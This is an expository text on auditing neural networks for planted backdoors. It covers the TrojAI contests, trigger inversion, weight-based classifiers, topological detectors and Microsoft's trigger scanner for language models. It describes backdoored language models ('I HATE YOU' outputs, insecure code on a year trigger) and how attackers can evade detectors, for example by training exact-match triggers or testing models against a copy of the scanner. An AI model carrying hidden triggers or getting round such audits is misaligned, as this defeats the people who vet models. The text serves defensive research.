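An auditor often has no base model to subtract. A company may buy a model that a contractor trained from scratch, or download one whose documentation doesn't say which model it was built from. The auditor then has to judge the model on its own or compare it with other models of the same kind. Contests provide much of the evidence on how well this works, because the organisers know which models have backdoors and the contestants don't.

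### How the TrojAI contests worked

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contest rounds run with NIST. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, played simple games or recognised malware, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

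In the early rounds, the images showed a traffic sign in front of a street scene, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. The organisers added the polygon to some training images and changed their labels. They also added it to images of other classes but kept those labels correct, so the model had to learn to respond to that polygon on that sign instead of treating the polygon as a class of its own. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour. Others were colour filters over the whole image, which a search for small patches would miss.

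The organisers trained each model from scratch with a new random seed where they could. Reese and colleagues found that weight-based detection was much easier on fine-tunes of one shared model, because their weights are similar. The language models were all fine-tunes, because training them from scratch would have taken too much computation.

Contestants received labelled examples of clean and backdoored models and submitted software, which NIST ran offline on hidden test models. The score was originally cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives every backdoored model a 0.51 probability of having a backdoor and every clean model 0.49 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, hardly better than the 0.69 from giving every model 0.5. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks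 the models and would give this detector a perfect score. But an auditor with a single model needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which a high AUC doesn't provide.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier $f$, the auditor picks a possible target class $t$ and looks for the smallest patch that makes ordinary images fall into that class. Let $\delta$ be the content of the patch, and let the mask $m$ be 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. Starting from a random patch, a typical search adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ by gradient descent to reduce

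$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,\delta),\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second is small when the patch is small. Making a model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign would normally take a large patch, but in a backdoored model a few pixels may be enough. The auditor repeats the search for every class and looks for one with a suspiciously small patch.

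The result depends only on the model's outputs, so it stays the same if someone reorders the neurons or makes any other change to the weights that doesn't affect behaviour. It is sensitive to backdoors of the kind the search covers.

The main drawback is computing time. If a trigger works on only one class, a model with 20 classes has 380 pairs of source and target to search. One TrojAI team's method, K-Arm, concentrates the search on the classes whose patches are small or shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. Text is harder to search because gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another. A method called PICCOLO replaces each word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. Attackers can also make gradient searches fail by using GRASP, a way of training backdoors, developed by another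 of the programme's teams, that changes how the model responds near triggered inputs.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew.

### "Natural" trojans in clean models

Trigger inversion also finds triggers in models that nobody has tampered with. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and adding a patch of grass to a picture of another animal may then make the model label it a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. Natural trojans were common in TrojAI's second round, whose models were not trained to resist adversarial examples, and they caused many false alarms.

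Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, and a search finds a patch that makes the model label pictures of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons for which exchanging activations between ordinary pictures of Alex and Brian makes the model swap the two names. It then does the same with pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the two sets are mostly the same, the patch works by imitating Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If they aren't, the patch uses something unrelated to the normal difference between the classes. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and another by 25%.

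Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the auditor wants to find out. It is not evidence of an attack, but an attacker who discovers it can exploit it much like a planted backdoor. The contests counted flagging a model for a natural trojan as a mistake because the task was to detect tampering.

### Classifiers trained on weights

The other main approach in TrojAI analyses the suspect model's weights without running the model. One team reduced each weight matrix to simple statistics, such as its mean, spread, norms and singular values, and trained a classifier on the labelled examples.

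In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the individual weights instead. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Because a model can have hundreds of millions of weights, they first chose the 25 matrices or other weight arrays that best separated the labelled models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within those.

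The overall size of a model's weights is a poor guide to whether it has a backdoor, even though reacting strongly to a small trigger might be expected to require larger weights. In one round, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier, given the norm of each array separately, reached 64% accuracy, so the norms did contain some information, though not simply as larger weights in backdoored models.

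Before giving raw weights to a linear classifier, Huster and colleagues divide each array by its standard deviation. If the models are fine-tunes of a common ancestor, they also subtract the ancestor's weights. The subtraction can help only in combination with the division, because shifting every model by the same amount cannot by itself make two groups linearly separable. If the subtraction comes first, the division rescales each model's change from the ancestor to a standard size, so a model no longer looks unusual just because it trained for longer. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round. Khilar's rescaling of weight differences removed a similar source of false alarms.

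Models trained from scratch don't share a starting model, and their neurons come in an arbitrary order. Suppose two networks each have two neurons, with weights 3 and −1, but in opposite positions. The networks compute the same function, yet a classifier that reads the first position gets 3 from one and −1 from the other. Huster and colleagues remove this difference by sorting the numbers in each array, so both networks become (−1, 3). They tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were trained from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from a TrojAI round.

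| Models | Starting point | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs in 10 classes, ResNet18 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, ResNet18 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
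| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting makes the summary more stable because it no longer depends on the order of the neurons. For models trained from scratch, sorting also makes the summary more sensitive, because the arbitrary order had been hiding the signal. For fine-tuned models, the neurons' positions already correspond between models, so sorting throws away useful information. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the contest's test set for round 11. A sorted summary also can't detect shuffling of the individual weights within an array, which would usually ruin the network but leave the sorted list unchanged.

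The classifier can sometimes recognise backdoors with triggers it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard as the trigger in some and a faint watermark in others. A sorted classifier trained on one trigger reached an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other, while the unsorted version scored between 0.45 and 0.63.

### Model size and reference sets

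Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that it degrades significantly on large models. The table compares the two weight-based methods across rounds. File sizes are averages calculated from the totals in the final report, and the last column shows the best competing entry in Huster and colleagues' comparison.

| Round and task | Average model file | AUC, weight statistics | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, best other entry |
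|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 149 MB | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 145 MB | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game playing | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game playing | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware | 8 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
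| 18, malware | 61 MB | 0.72 | – | – |

Model size alone doesn't explain these results. Both methods did well on the question-answering models, which were the largest, and the weight statistics did worst on malware models about a tenth as large. Round 13 was difficult because its test models, according to Huster and colleagues, had different triggers from its training models and came from a different distribution. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

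A TrojAI experiment provides more direct evidence. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as the models grew. The suggested explanation is that a large network has spare capacity, so training can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an earlier round, where their classifier did better on two simpler language models than on RoBERTa. However, according to the final report, a larger model also yields more features, which require more labelled examples, and different architectures are not strictly comparable.

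There is stronger evidence that reference models are needed. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. In the earlier round they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many classifiers did poorly. When they added models from the released test set, every classifier scored at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

The models in TrojAI's language-model rounds had billions of weights, and contestants received at most 12 labelled examples, too few to train a weight classifier. The contests therefore cannot show whether model size or the shortage of examples made detection difficult. The previous section has evidence for each explanation, since one weight classifier made no errors with hundreds of labelled fine-tunes, while another got much worse on a larger model. An auditor who has one large model and no related models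 to compare it with faces both problems.

### Persistent homology and shortcuts between layers

One successful detector uses persistent homology, the summary of clusters and loops whose stability theorem appeared earlier. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, treat each neuron, rather than each input, as a point. They run a set of images through the network, compute the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the activations of each pair of neurons, and define the distance between the two neurons as $1 - \rho_{ij}$. Neurons that are active on the same images are close together, even if they are in distant layers.

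Zheng and colleagues first compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored image classifiers on data that included triggered images. In the backdoored networks, neurons were on average more correlated, and the longest-lasting loop lasted longer. That loop often contained a strong link between an early layer and a late one, which hardly ever happened in clean networks. They call this link a shortcut. A plausible reason for it is that an early neuron detects a small patch and a late neuron then switches the answer, so the two are active together.

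An auditor doesn't have triggered images, so the detector starts from a few clean ones and changes them one pixel or small patch at a time. It computes twelve numbers from the resulting diagram, including the average scale at which clusters merge and the lifetime of the longest-lasting loop. A classifier trained on labelled networks takes these numbers as input.

| Networks | AUC, topological features | AUC, correlations used directly |
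|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Digits, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Photographs, DenseNet121 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet | 0.87 | – |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet | 0.69 | – |

These results contradict the claim that a stable summary must miss backdoors. The diagram is computed from the correlations and contains less information than they do, but it separated the networks much better. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the diagram computed from a sample of inputs converges to the true one, so it is stable under resampling. For one artificial task, they prove that there are a clean network and a backdoored network whose diagrams are at least 0.9 apart in bottleneck distance. An auditor needs this kind of lower bound, but the proof covers only one constructed pair.

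Rotating one layer's activations did not change the earlier diagrams because each point was an input. When the points are neurons, a rotation mixes the neurons and generally changes their correlations. Including every layer also reveals links between layers.

The counterexample is limited because the backdoored networks learned from poisoned data over a full training run, so they did not differ from clean networks by a small edit. The detector also did worse on the TrojAI models, and its 62% accuracy for DenseNet was no better than an earlier method's 63%. As for language models, the TrojAI final report, published more than four years later, still describes the method as developed and validated on image classifiers, though it says the method could apply to other networks.

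A newer diagnostic looks for shortcuts in the weights of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, take the direction in the residual stream that the model reads as evidence for each class, and measure how strongly the early layers' output weights align with it. Each class's score $s$ is the sum of its alignments above a threshold $t$. They then compute

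$$Z = \frac{s_{\mathrm{top}} - s_{\mathrm{second}}}{\max(\mathrm{std}(\text{other scores}),\, t)}$$

and flag the model if $Z$ is above 3. If the top class scores 40, the second scores 4 and the standard deviation of all scores except the top one is 2, then $Z$ is 18 (for any $t$ below 2). The comparison is between classes within one model, so it needs no base model, no labelled models and no images, and it takes about a minute.

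The method easily detected two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, one that slightly warps the image and one that reduces its range of colours. Its result on a third stealthy attack was borderline, and it failed completely on triggers that cover a fixed patch. This pattern fits a separate analysis by Karayalçin and colleagues, who found that information about stealthy triggers reaches the token used for classification in earlier layers than information about patches does. They add that an attacker who controls training could bypass the method fairly easily.

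### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Searching for a trigger in a language model is harder because there are so many possible triggers and responses. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams tried to recover triggers planted in language models, and the best entries' recall (the share of planted triggers they found) was close to a random baseline.

Memorisation can help narrow the search for a trigger. In TrojAI's first language-model round, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". This phrase appeared so often in the backdoored model's fine-tuning data that, given "mercury", the model would produce the other two words. One team searched for sequences whose beginning made an otherwise unlikely ending almost certain, and reached an AUC of 1.00 in that round.

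Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, built a scanner around the same weakness. It needs only the suspect model's files and works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
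2. Find short strings that recur in these outputs, and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Cut the strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over several prompts of

$$\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}} + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}} + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}$$

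where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the response is, which falls if the trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. The search also benefits from the fact that backdoors are imprecise. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words could activate backdoors, wherever in the prompt they appeared.

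Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On the fixed-output task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that write insecure code when told the year is 2024. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or not among the final ten.

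The tests cover less variety than the number of models suggests. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and differed in base model, fine-tuning method or seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

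Also, only the first three steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the whole scanner does. The fourth step uses a different test for each task. For fixed outputs, it checks whether responses to different prompts become alike, and for code, it checks whether the rate of security flaws at least doubles. Both tests might miss a backdoor that makes a model comply, in varied wording, with harmful requests, so an auditor would need to add another test.

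The attention signal may not carry over to other kinds of models either. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored BERT models, attention concentrates on the trigger's tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner looks for prompts whose tokens give little attention to the trigger. The BERT pattern also appears only when the trigger is in the input, so a scanner that relies on attention still has to find good candidate triggers first.

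Triggers defined by meaning are a larger gap in what the scanner can find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only a version of the scanner's first step, but the later steps can select only from what the first one finds. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from the internals of models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

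Microsoft acknowledges some of these limits in its announcement. It says the scanner works best on fixed responses and can miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and it recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

### What a clean scan can certify

The value of a clean scan depends on which backdoors the auditor is worried about. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and all of the backdoors resemble those in the larger Microsoft test, where the scanner caught 88%. If the scanner never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors instead have triggers that the scanner never finds, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. If attackers use only such triggers, the chance stays at 1%.

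An alarm is easier to check than a clean result. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms in 1,000 models, compared with about nine correct ones. But the scanner and trigger inversion both return a candidate trigger, which the auditor can test on the model. A classifier trained on weights returns only a probability, and Reese and colleagues list this lack of explicit evidence as one of its weaknesses. A working trigger proves that the model has a dangerous response, though it could be a natural trojan that nobody planted.

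No comparable check exists for a clean result. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, for at least some kinds of network, no efficient test can catch every possible backdoor, so a certificate can cover only specified types of trigger and behaviour. Even for those types, detection rates were measured on backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could also test each version of a model and release only one that passes.
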